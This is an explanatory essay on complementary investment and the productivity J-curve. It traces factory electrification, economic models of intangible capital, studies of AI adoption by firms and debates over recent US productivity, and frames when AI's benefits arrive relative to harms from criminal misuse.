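# Complementary investment and the timing of AI's harms and benefits

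## What is complementary investment, and what is the timing gap?

Complementary investment is the money and time that people spend on whatever else must change before a new technology becomes useful to them. Economists use the idea to explain why electricity and computers took decades to make businesses more productive, and some expect artificial intelligence (AI) to follow the same course. A company can buy access to an AI model in an afternoon but then spend years working out how to use it. People who mean harm can often buy the same access. Whether fraudsters, hackers and weapon makers also need years to make use of it affects how much time a society has to prepare. If misuse needs little preparation, the harms of a new capability may arrive before most of its benefits, and before defenders have learned to use it.

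Economists class electricity and computing as general-purpose technologies. The usual definition comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who in 1995 gave three properties: such a technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts its users to invent further things around it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that AI, and machine learning in particular, meets all three. It is not always clear which technologies qualify. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) considers proposed lists running from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and doubts that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions. But the delay comes from the further inventing, which takes time and money, whichever technologies are on the list.

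When a restaurant starts accepting orders online, the software costs little and works the same evening. But the owner still has to enter the menu and keep it current, the cooks have to fit delivery orders between those from the dining room, and someone has to learn by trial which dishes, such as fried fish, don't travel well. This work is complementary investment. It produces intangible capital, which here means a routine that works on a busy Saturday night, staff who know it, and a list of dishes that are still good after twenty minutes in a box. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list corporate equivalents, including new business processes, managerial experience and trained workers, and point out that such assets do not readily show up on a balance sheet or in national statistics. While the staff are building these assets, they serve fewer meals, so the restaurant looks less productive just when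 it is investing most. Economists call this dip and the later rise the productivity J-curve.

### Electric motors in American factories

The standard historical case is the electrification of factories. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, used it in a short 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. His longer essay on the same parallel, *Computer and Dynamo*, treated both computers and dynamos (electric generators) as "general purpose engines". *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) had already reconstructed the engineering of factory electrification from trade journals of the period.

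A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned iron or steel shafts about three inches thick. The shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected them to the machines. All the shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts so that the belts could reach them, regardless of the order of the work.

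The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the rest. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. This kind of change gained little because energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a unit of output, by Devine's estimate. Better systems followed, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines. These typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, which reduced total cost by less than 1 percent. In the early 1890s, steam was often still cheaper for plants that used a lot of power.

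The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Wires could carry power anywhere, so machines could stand in the order of the work and material could move forward through the plant without doubling back. Overhead cranes could run where the shafts had been. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter, and many had a single story. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports that manufacturers often got 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These were early adopters describing their own plants, so the figure is probably too high, but even a much lower one would exceed the savings on coal.

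Buying the motor gave an owner none of this. Someone had to redesign the building, the order of the machines and the handling of materials. The machines also had to change. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their product line to individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Tim Harford, in the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, adds that owners had to recruit, train and pay people differently, since workers now had more control over their own pace. Engineers had to work out the details anew for many kinds of factory in many places. David, quoted in Pethokoukis (2023), *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, describes the result as "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers". This cadre was also intangible capital, though no single firm owned it.

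Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. By Devine's figures, they made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing in 1899, about 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. David and Wright describe a pause of some three decades in which manufacturing's total factor productivity (output relative to the combined inputs of labor and capital) grew by less than one percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than five percent a year, a surge that began about 36 years after the first factory motor.

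### Why the delay was so long

Historians disagree about what caused the delay, and the cause affects whether a criminal would face the same one. David attributed much of it to old factories. A factory built around steam or water power still worked, and its owner would have lost money by scrapping it early.

Records of individual factories partly support his account. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, assembled reports from North Carolina manufacturers, including 714 cotton mills. The share of these mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Manufacturers who electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those who did not, so the holdouts were forgoing real gains. Mills that ran on water power switched less readily than those that ran on steam, which Damron attributes to money already invested in the old equipment. He also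 found that corporations switched more readily than partnerships and individual owners, probably because they could raise the capital, and that a hydropower plant encouraged switching only within about 30 kilometers. The last two findings concern whether an owner could afford electricity or get it at all, and have little to do with reorganizing a factory.

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) makes that point much more strongly. The paper compares industries that used a lot of energy with industries that used little, both in urban counties within 70 kilometers of an early hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away. Near the plants, where power was cheap, the energy-intensive industries were already pulling ahead by 1900. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, they had also invested in more equipment and changed their mix of workers. When the economists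 ignored location and compared only industries, they found the familiar long lag. Electricity therefore brought gains sooner in places that could get it cheaply than in the country as a whole.

This is strong evidence against the view that reorganization must take a generation, but it does not refute David's account. Fiszbein and colleagues measure output per worker, which rises even if a firm only buys more machinery, while David and Wright describe a pause in total factor productivity. A factory could also change its workforce within a decade without fully redesigning itself around unit drive, a change Devine dates to the years after the First World War.

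Electricity was not the only cause of productivity growth in the 1920s. David and Wright give equal attention to the labor market. They note that mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, and employers had begun to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), in *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, find lower productivity growth between 1899 and 1941 than appears in the older series David and Wright used. An earlier version of the study, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, rejects the claim that growth spread from one dominant technology such as electricity. But according to Damron's summary, work by David and by Bakker and colleagues credits electrification with a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing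 productivity from 1919 to 1929.

Manufacturers, then, spent part of those decades waiting for affordable power and part of them learning what to do with it. Their old plant slowed them down, while newcomers had none to replace. According to Devine, the electric utilities sold their services more easily to firms that were putting up new buildings than to firms that already generated their own electricity. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, because the gains from unit drive did not come automatically. A swindler who takes up AI is like a newcomer because he has little to replace, and he may find a supplier that offers similar help, but he may also have to learn how to use AI for fraud.

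### From capability to counted effect

A capability goes through five stages before its effect appears in statistics. A firm or a criminal may be quick at one stage and slow at another, so the total time AI takes to have an effect is too coarse a measure for comparing them. The table shows the stages for factory electrification and for an invented case in which a speech clinic and a scammer both use a model that can imitate a voice from a short recording.

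| Stage | Factory electrification | Speech clinic | Swindler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | Reliable motors of more than one horsepower, from 1885 | A developer has a model that imitates voices | The same model |
| The actor gains access | Affordable power from utilities, for most factories only in the 1910s | The clinic buys a license | The swindler signs up, steals an account or downloads a free copy |
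| The actor builds complements | New layouts, machine tools and engineering skills | Consent forms, staff training, a link to patients' devices | Recordings of relatives, a script, callers, bank accounts to receive the money |
| The use has effects | More output from the same labor and capital | Patients who lost their speech talk in their own voices | Victims lose their savings |
| Someone counts the effects | Productivity statistics for the 1920s | Clinical studies, health statistics | Police reports, bank records |

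The adoption lag is the time between an actor's gaining access to an AI capability and using it effectively. In the table, it is the time the clinic spends on consent forms and training, or the time the swindler spends finding recordings and bank accounts. The lag varies by actor and use, so the same model can have a long adoption lag in a hospital and a short one in a call center. It does not include the wait for access, which made up much of the delay in using electricity for factories far from a power plant.

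The timing gap is the difference between when a capability's benefits arrive and when its harms arrive:

timing gap = date of benefits − date of harms

The timing gap is positive if the harms come first. The date of each harm or benefit is the date of access plus the adoption lag plus any further delay before the use has an effect. Suppose the clinic and the swindler gain access on the same day, the clinic takes 24 months to adopt the model and the swindler takes six, and the effects follow immediately. The timing gap is then plus 18 months. If the developer instead gives clinics access 20 months before the public release, the clinic's patients benefit four months after the release and the swindler's first victims lose money six months after it. The gap is then minus two months, even though the swindler still adopts the model four times as fast.

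Even if criminals adopt AI quickly, its harms may not arrive before its benefits, and the order can differ from one capability to the next. Telephone fraud needs few complementary investments, but a weapon that requires a laboratory, materials and skilled people needs many, and the same scientific capability might help a drug company well before it helped anyone build the weapon. The timing gap also doesn't measure size, so a harm that arrives first may stay small, and one that arrives last may outweigh all the earlier benefits.

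The timing gap is hard to measure, partly because effects aren't always counted when they occur. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that official figures understate productivity growth while firms are building intangible capital, because those figures don't count that capital as output. Harms also go uncounted, for instance when a victim is too embarrassed to report a fraud or never learns that the voice on the phone was artificial. Either error can move the apparent gap by years.

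The apparent gap also depends on what is compared. Comparing a swindler's first success with an improvement at the average clinic almost guarantees that harms will seem to come first. Electricity also had early successes. Printers and publishers already held more than a quarter of the electric motor capacity in American manufacturing in 1889, three decades before the national productivity figures moved. A fair comparison looks at harms and benefits at the same stage, whether that is first use or widespread effect.

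The harms in the timing gap come from deliberate misuse, in which someone uses AI to defraud people, break into computers or hurt people. The benefits include defense, as when a bank uses AI to catch fraudsters. The comparison excludes accidents and job losses, however serious, because they mostly result from legitimate use and so share its adoption lag. A hospital has to adopt an AI system before the system can misread a scan there, and a firm that replaces clerks with software has usually done much of the reorganizing first.

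## How does the productivity J-curve work?

The productivity J-curve arises because statisticians don't count some of what firms produce and later use. When a restaurant's cook spends an afternoon learning which dishes travel well, her wages count as an input, but the list she comes up with doesn't count as output, so measured productivity is too low. A year later, the list helps sell meals that count as output, but statisticians don't count the list as an input, so measured productivity is too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues modeled an economy in which firms do this and worked out how large each error is and which is larger at each stage.

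### The model

Nobody observes total factor productivity directly. Statisticians take the growth of output, subtract the growth that extra capital and labor would explain, and call the rest productivity growth:

`g_A = g_Y − (rK/Y)g_K − (wL/Y)g_L`

The letter g stands for a growth rate. Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labor, and A is total factor productivity. A unit of capital earns r and a unit of labor earns w, so the two fractions are the shares of output that go to capital owners and to workers. If workers receive 60 percent of output and hours rise by 1 percent, statisticians expect 0.6 percent more output from the extra hours.

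Brynjolfsson and colleagues add a stock of intangible capital, U, which the official figures omit. Firms use it to produce things, and they also produce more of it:

`Y + φI_U = A*F*(K, U, L)`

The left side is everything the economy makes: measured output plus new intangible assets, where I_U is the quantity of those assets and φ is their price. On the right, F* gives the amount that capital, intangible capital and labor can produce together, and A* is true total factor productivity. Subtracting true productivity growth from official productivity growth gives the error:

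`g_A − g_A* = η(g_A − g_IU) + (1 − η)(r_U U/Y)g_U`

Here η is the share of new intangible assets in everything the economy makes, g_IU is the growth of investment in them, and r_U is what a unit of intangible capital earns. The part beginning with η is the missing output. When intangible investment grows faster than measured productivity, as it does when firms rush to adopt a new technology, this part is negative and official growth is too low. The part ending with g_U is the missing input. Statisticians credit productivity with output that came from intangible assets, which makes official growth too high by the growth of those assets times their share of total output.

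The missing output comes first because firms must build an asset before they can use it; the algebra alone doesn't require this order. While a technology is new, investment grows quickly and the stock of these assets is still small, so official growth is too low. Later the stock is large and investment has slowed, so official growth is too high. If investment and the stock eventually grow at the same steady rate, the errors roughly cancel.

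To apply the model to data, the economists had to simplify it, because nobody has figures for U. They assumed that intangible capital grows as fast as ordinary capital. They also allowed for a common practice among statisticians, who treat whatever workers don't receive as the earnings of measured capital. True growth then becomes:

`g_A* = (1 − η)g_A + η(g_IU − g_K)`

Suppose intangible investment is 10 percent of total output and official productivity growth is 1 percent a year. If intangible investment grows by 15 percent a year and capital by 3 percent, true productivity growth is 2.1 percent, about twice the official figure. If intangible investment then slows to 2 percent a year, true growth is 0.8 percent, so the official figure is too high.

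### A company over six years

The table gives illustrative numbers for an invented company whose staff and equipment stay the same for six years and can make 100 units of output a year. The company diverts a tenth of this capacity to redesigning its work around an AI system in years 2 and 3, and a twentieth in year 4. The new routines start to help in year 4 and work fully from year 5.

| Year | Measured output | Intangible assets built | Contribution of intangible assets | Measured productivity | True productivity |
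|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 99 | 5 | 4 | 99 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 0 | 10 | 110 | 100 |
| 6 | 110 | 0 | 10 | 110 | 100 |

Measured productivity is measured output divided by the 100 units of labor and capital. True productivity also counts new assets as output and the contribution of existing assets as input. In year 4, for example, the company makes 99 + 5 = 104 units with 100 + 4 = 104 units of input.

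Measured productivity falls by a tenth and then rises to a tenth above where it began, while true productivity stays constant. The company makes ten more units in year 5 than in year 1, but these are the return on 25 units of earlier effort, and economists attribute the return on an investment to capital rather than to productivity. A useful new technology would probably raise true productivity as well, but the example leaves that out so that the whole J in the measured column is measurement error.

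The delay is real for customers, though. They get fewer units for three years, and by the end of year 6 they have received 599 in total, one fewer than if the company had changed nothing. Annual output is higher than it would have been from year 5, but customers don't gain overall until year 7.

### Finding hidden assets in share prices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate assets that balance sheets mostly omit. If a company has $1 million of equipment and investors value the company at $2 million, they presumably think it owns something else worth $1 million. The researchers estimated how much market value was associated with each kind of asset, using about 268,000 company-years of records from publicly traded American companies between 1962 and 2017. A dollar of assets on the balance sheet was associated with almost exactly a dollar of market value. A dollar of accumulated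 research and development was associated with $1.50 to $2.80, depending on what else they controlled for. They interpret the amount above a dollar as intangible capital that companies build alongside their research.

They had no comparable company records for computer hardware and software, which matter more for the result, so they assumed that each dollar of either corresponded to $10 of market value: $1 for the hardware or software itself and $9 for hidden assets. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang had estimated this market value at about $12, with a standard error of $4, so values from roughly $4 to $20 would fit its data.

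On this assumption, true total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. In the version published in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the 15.9 percent to intangibles related to hardware and software. Software accounts for most of it. At the end of the 1990s, the error from software intangibles alone made official productivity growth too low by up to 1.25 percentage points a year. The error shrank to almost nothing around 2010 and grew again to 0.3 points by the end of 2016.

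Hardware was further along its curve. Companies slowed their investment in it after the dot-com crash, so official productivity growth was at times slightly too high. Research and development produced almost no J-curve, although companies spend a great deal on it and build large intangible assets around it. They have invested in it steadily for decades, so the missing output and the missing input nearly cancel. The adjustment lowers the 2017 productivity level by 1.6 percent. A technology can need a lot of complementary investment without distorting the productivity statistics, as long as that investment isn't growing unusually fast.

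Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more tentative about AI. American output was growing more slowly than before the 2008 recession, a shortfall of about $107 billion a year. Companies' measured investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016, so each of those dollars would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment to explain the shortfall. The researchers consider this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies invested far less in AI.

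### How far to trust the estimates

The method works only if investors value companies correctly, and it misses any intangible asset that companies don't build alongside a measured one. Share prices can also be high because a company faces little competition and can charge well above its costs. Investors will pay for those excess profits, which economists call rents. Crouzet and Eberly (2023), in *Rents and Intangible Capital*, split the gap between American companies' high valuations and their sluggish investment into the value of intangibles, rents on physical capital, and rents on the intangibles themselves. Intangibles explain a significant part of the gap, especially in fast-growing sectors, but a calculation that attributes all of the excess valuation to them will be too high wherever rents are large.

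The $10 assumption is a bigger weakness. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat the calculation with $5, $3 and $2, the correction for software shrinks but is still noticeable and still grows over time. The direction of the error is therefore much better supported than the figure of 15.9 percent.

Nor can the J-curve explain away the slow productivity growth of the years after 2004, as one might hope. Official growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017. Adjusted growth fell even further, from 2.20 percent to 0.71 percent, because firms were also building hidden assets on a large scale in the 1990s. To explain a slowdown, mismeasurement has to get worse at the right moment. That could have happened if each dollar of software had come with more hidden assets after 2004 than before, but other studies give little support to such explanations:

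- Byrne (2016) and two co-authors found considerable mismeasurement in the United States, particularly of information technology, but no evidence that it had worsened since the early 2000s.
- Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, found a slowdown in dozens of countries, and its size had nothing to do with how heavily a country relied on information technology.
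- Goodridge and Haskel (2022), in *Accounting for the slowdown in UK innovation and productivity*, used direct estimates of intangible investment in 40 British industries. Counting all of it as output explained about 5 percent of the slowdown in labor productivity.

The British estimates are based on what firms spend, so they would undervalue assets that turn out to be worth much more than they cost. But the slowdown remains even with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' larger estimates.

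The J-curve is almost impossible to disprove if low productivity counts as evidence that firms are investing and high productivity counts as evidence that the investment is paying off. In February 2026, Ma (2026) reported in *Fortune* on a debate about whether the American economy had reached the "harvest phase", when the investment pays off. In the Federal Reserve Board staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, output per hour has grown solidly but total factor productivity only modestly. New equipment alone can raise output per hour, so these figures don't yet show that the earlier investment is paying off. To make a convincing case that it is,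 economists would need evidence of that investment, such as training budgets or redesigned jobs, as well as the later rise in productivity.

### Mismeasurement and real adjustment costs

In the six-year example, all the effort that the company diverted in years 2 and 3 became an asset. Real reorganizations usually waste some effort. Suppose that four of the ten diverted units go on mistakes, idle machines and scrapped work, and only six produce useful routines. True productivity then falls to 96. Measured productivity is 90 in either case, so the official figures don't show whether any of the effort was wasted.

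Brynjolfsson and colleagues count adjustment costs as intangible assets because a competitor would also have to pay them to get the same working system. This makes sense for valuing a company, and share prices can't separate adjustment costs from other intangible assets. But work that ends up as scrap is still lost, whatever investors later pay for the company. American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI appear to have had such losses, according to a study abstract quoted by the economics blogger himaginary (2025) in *米国における産業AIの台頭*.

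In the model, the J-curve is only measurement error. Syverson, one of the model's three authors, called it "a (mis-)measurement phenomenon" in a 2022 talk. Many people use the term more broadly for any dip that comes before a payoff. Mismeasurement and a real dip can occur together. *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a St. Louis Fed speech on monetary policy, argues that firms spend resources on AI now and get the output later, and that their complementary investments are notoriously hard to measure.

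The timing gap depends more on whether people already have a benefit than on whether statistics record it. Syverson (2018), in *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, lists mismeasurement and implementation lags as separate explanations for disappointing statistics. If statisticians have overlooked a benefit, people already have it and better statistics would reveal it, but if firms still have to reorganize, better statistics wouldn't make the benefit arrive sooner. *Position* (2026), a paper on why adopting AI doesn't guarantee higher productivity, similarly argues that an organization without suitable staff will fail to gain from AI whether one measures quantity, quality or worker satisfaction.

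The adoption lag should include only the time needed to build complements, because only that time delays benefits. In the example, customers wait until year 5 for extra output whether true productivity stays at 100 or falls to 96. Waste prolongs the wait only if the company has to redo some of the work, and accounting errors don't prolong it.

### Why harms are easier to date than benefits

AI's harms also tend to leave clearer records than its benefits. A fraud has a victim, a date and a sum of money, and the victim may report it to a bank or the police within days. Many victims never report it, so the totals are too low, but a few reports are enough to show that a harm has begun. A benefit is usually the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI. Nobody files a report when AI helps a doctor notice a tumor a month earlier, or when a bank's software stops a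 fraud before the customer hears of it.

Many benefits never enter output statistics. *AI and the Economy* (2026) mentions hard-to-measure improvements in quality, convenience, personalization and access to information. Equitable Growth's *Why the mismeasurement explanation for the U.S. productivity slowdown misses the mark* gives the example of Google, a free service that can make a person much more productive. According to the article, such services probably don't explain most of the slowdown. But a benefit too small to explain a national slowdown can still be large compared with the losses from a new kind of fraud.

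Output statistics are also a poor record of harm. When a swindler empties someone's bank account, money changes hands but measured output hardly changes. Some harmful work even adds to output, because firms earn revenue from it. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives the design of algorithms for online manipulation as an example of a new task that may have negative social value. Researchers therefore look for harms in incident reports and for benefits in economic statistics, and the two sources register effects with different delays.

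This can create a timing gap where none exists. Suppose that a speech clinic and a swindler both start to use a voice model effectively six months after its release. The first victim goes to the police one month later, but the patients' improvement takes 24 months to appear in health statistics. The true timing gap is zero, yet the harms seem to arrive 23 months before the benefits:

apparent timing gap = true timing gap + delay in counting benefits − delay in counting harms

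The opposite error is also possible. A company may not discover a break-in until years later, so AI-assisted harm can begin well before anyone counts it.

Incident reports also leave out most of criminals' preparation. When a firm spends two years learning to use AI, it still has to pay its staff, and its struggles show up in surveys and productivity figures. But a scammer can spend the same time writing scripts that fool nobody and leave almost no trace until one works. Comparisons of firms' productivity with criminals' reported takings therefore track firms from the start of their J-curve but criminals only from the end of theirs. Direct tests avoid part of this problem because researchers can observe when a tool starts to help a doctor, a programmer or a simulated attacker without waiting for productivity figures or incident reports.

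## How long are AI's benefits taking to arrive?

Some of AI's benefits arrive within minutes of people getting access to it, while others take years. Most businesses have yet to see a measurable gain. The most complete record of benefits arriving slowly comes from American factories. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to study what happened to manufacturers after they adopted AI.

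### What happened in American factories

The researchers used two surveys. The survey for 2017 covered about 55,000 manufacturing firms, and the researchers used other official records to compare each firm with itself in 2012 and follow it to 2021. The survey for 2021 covered about 28,500 individual plants. It asked managers whether they used AI for work such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they had technologies such as machine vision. Both surveys predate generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The AI in these factories inspected parts through cameras or predicted when a machine would fail, rather than writing text or code.

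*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 23 percent of plants used any AI in 2021. Managers' most common reasons for not using it were cost and the lack of a suitable use. Plants that had been more productive beforehand were no more likely to adopt it.

The researchers scored each plant on how much AI it used. A plant that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between plants) had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, after adjustment for size, industry, age, management and equipment. Without the adjustment for equipment, output per worker hardly differed, so heavier users of AI produced about as much per worker but used more machinery. When the researchers compared each firm with its own past, they found a similar loss of about 2 percent between 2012 and 2017 for each standard deviation of AI use.

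These averages may understate the losses, because well-run plants tend to adopt new technology first and would have done well anyway. To correct for this, economists look for an instrumental variable, something that makes a plant more likely to adopt AI but doesn't otherwise affect its productivity. McElheran and colleagues used managers' answers about what held them back. About 12 percent named a lack of AI expertise. The other plants scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their output per worker was about 6 percent lower. If AI caused that whole difference, a full standard deviation of AI use, about twelve times as much, would cut output per worker by more than half. The same method gives a loss of about 44 percent in total factor productivity.

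That figure applies only to marginal adopters, the plants that adopted AI only because they happened to have the expertise. They made up about 3 percent of the sample. The method can't measure how AI affected plants that would have adopted it anyway, hiring experts if necessary. The marginal plants were 60 percent less likely than average to be highly digitized, which probably left them with poor data for the AI to learn from. They were also about half as likely to share a site with their firm's headquarters.

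Even for these plants the estimate is fragile, because scaling up a small difference also scales up any error in it. If AI caused only half of the gap between the plants, the loss would be about 25 percent rather than 44. The researchers checked for other causes by looking at workshops that make one-off products, where the answer about expertise predicted neither AI use nor output. This suggests that the answer has little connection to productivity except through AI.

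The loss was at least partly real, not just the mismeasurement that the J-curve model describes. As marginal adopters used more AI, they accumulated more half-finished goods, acquired more robots and employed fewer people. Each standard-deviation increase in AI use reduced their profit by about $11 million, roughly what the average plant earned in a year.

Early adopters later grew faster. Among firms that survived from 2017 to 2021, each standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.8 percent more growth in employment, 0.5 percent more in revenue and 0.3 percent more in output per worker. Manufacturing employment as a whole fell by 1.5 percent over those four years. The pattern is J-shaped, but a 0.3 percent rise recovers only a fraction of a 2 percent loss, and the average excludes firms that failed. These data can't be used to calculate how long firms take to recover the loss, because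 the surveys don't record the year a firm adopted AI.

AI's effect depended heavily on age. The estimates imply that firms younger than about 13 years had already gained from AI by 2017, while older firms had lost. In the 2021 data, plants at least 25 years old accounted for nearly all of the loss. When these plants adopted AI, they dropped management practices that had served them well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure that everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' loss to this. That share is rough, because they took the value of such practices partly from a field experiment in Indian factories. But it means that older plants were destroying intangible capital as well as building it, a problem that affects young firms less because they have fewer old routines to lose.

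Firms that were expanding into new markets also lost less than others. When some of a company's plants adopted AI, output per worker rose by about 40 percent at the plants that hadn't. This estimate comes from the same instrumental-variable method and should be treated with the same caution, but it suggests that a company can gain from AI while the plant that installs it is still losing.

### Generative AI in large companies

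A company can start using generative AI without installing cameras or robots, but few large companies have rebuilt their work around it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tracked the large American companies in the S&P 500 index from 2016 to 2025. It used a language model to grade the passages about AI in each company's annual report to regulators, on a scale from no mention of AI use to deep integration across the business. In 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 11 percent of the companies had integrated AI deeply, and another 10 percent used it in production and expected financial results from it. The combined share of these two groups had been 5 percent in 2022. Two-thirds of the companies in them in 2025 were technology companies. The law forbids companies from misleading investors in these reports, so the reports are better evidence than press releases,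 but companies still choose what to mention.

Profits outside the technology sector also followed a J-curve. The researchers compared each company with itself in other years and with other companies in the same year. A company's profit margin was 2.7 percentage points lower in the pilot stage than without AI, and 12.6 points higher after deep integration. The evidence for the early dip is weak, because the dip is no longer statistically significant when companies are compared only with others in the same sector and year. The estimate of the later gain is based on only 19 companies. Technology companies had no dip.

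Profitable companies can also better afford AI, so some of the higher margins may be a cause of deep adoption rather than a result. Yu and colleagues make no claim about causes. They found no link between deep integration and revenue per employee, and the pilot stage was associated with about 4 percent less revenue per employee than not using AI. This is consistent with the higher margins, because a company can widen its margin without raising revenue per employee, for instance by spending less on suppliers.

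Companies that have bought generative AI are using it much more than they did at first. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to large organizations. OpenAI employed or paid all of the researchers. The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organizations that had joined by June 2025. Use began growing faster in early 2026 among both older and newer customers. If customers had only been learning by experience, growth should have sped up first among the older ones, so better models or features probably contributed. To that extent, a supplier can shorten its customers' adoption lag by improving its product.

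The American companies that bought the product were larger than those that didn't, with median revenue of about $2.3 billion compared with $210 million. They had also spent more per employee over the years on administration, sales, research and software. This fits the theory that AI benefits firms sooner if they already own intangible capital, although such firms may simply buy more of every new product. Chatterji and colleagues measured use, not productivity, and they describe organizations as still learning how to fit AI into their work.

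Most businesses are much smaller and have done less. According to figures that Yu and colleagues cite, 19.8 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau in late April 2026 that they had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks, and 23 percent expected to do so within six months. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the share was 35.3 percent in late March. In October 2025, when the Bureau asked more narrowly about using AI to produce goods and services, 10 percent had said yes. The change of wording may account for much of the apparent doubling. On the old wording, the share had risen by four percentage points in a year.

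Many chief executives see no result from AI, which isn't surprising when it is used so little. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that economists are again discussing the computer paradox that David tried to explain.

### Is AI already raising American productivity?

Output per hour in the United States grew by 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent a year in the previous business cycle, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Economists disagree about how much of the difference is due to AI.

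Productivity figures for a single quarter are too unreliable to settle the question. On November 5 the Bureau estimated that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). On December 8 it raised this estimate to 4.9 percent and changed its manufacturing figure from a gain of 0.3 percent to a loss of 0.5 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that growth had slowed in the first quarter, so an observer could have reached opposite conclusions six months apart.

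The argument that AI is raising productivity rests largely on data from 2025. Ma reported that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who worked on both the J-curve model and the factory study, calculated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent that year, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. The government had just revised job growth down by about 403,000 while output was growing strongly, so the increased output had come from fewer workers than expected. Ma also quotes Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics, who noted that information and communication companies were raising output while cutting staff. Brown thought the first cuts had probably corrected overhiring during the pandemic, but the cuts continued as business boomed, and he concluded that AI was contributing a lot.

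Brynjolfsson himself said that confirming the trend would take several more periods of strong growth. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm, which is a reason to look for independent support. That support is mixed.

The timing fits his view poorly. His co-author Syverson writes in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group that growth has been faster since mid-2022, when ChatGPT did not yet exist and investment in AI was small compared with the economy. Americans had also been changing jobs and founding businesses at an unusual rate since the pandemic, which could have started the acceleration. He adds that AI may be contributing by now even if something else started it. Carollo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the timing and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

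Syverson also checked whether productivity had picked up most in the sectors that use AI most. It had, but the correlation was so weak that it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, because its productivity accelerated sharply even though it uses little AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson admits that dropping the one sector that doesn't fit is statistically risky.

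Other explanations for the productivity gains don't involve AI. According to Federal Reserve research reported in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), much of the improvement came from increased investment and heavier use of equipment and labor. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that growth in total factor productivity did not explain the gains of 2024 and 2025, and that by his calculation this growth had turned negative in 2026. Average productivity can also rise because low-productivity jobs disappear. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* mentions tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from farming and construction, and a sharp fall in temporary employment.

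Spending on data centers cannot fully explain several years of faster growth, although skeptics often credit it with producing that growth. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to simulate an economy without that spending. It found that the construction boom had raised output by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6 percent.

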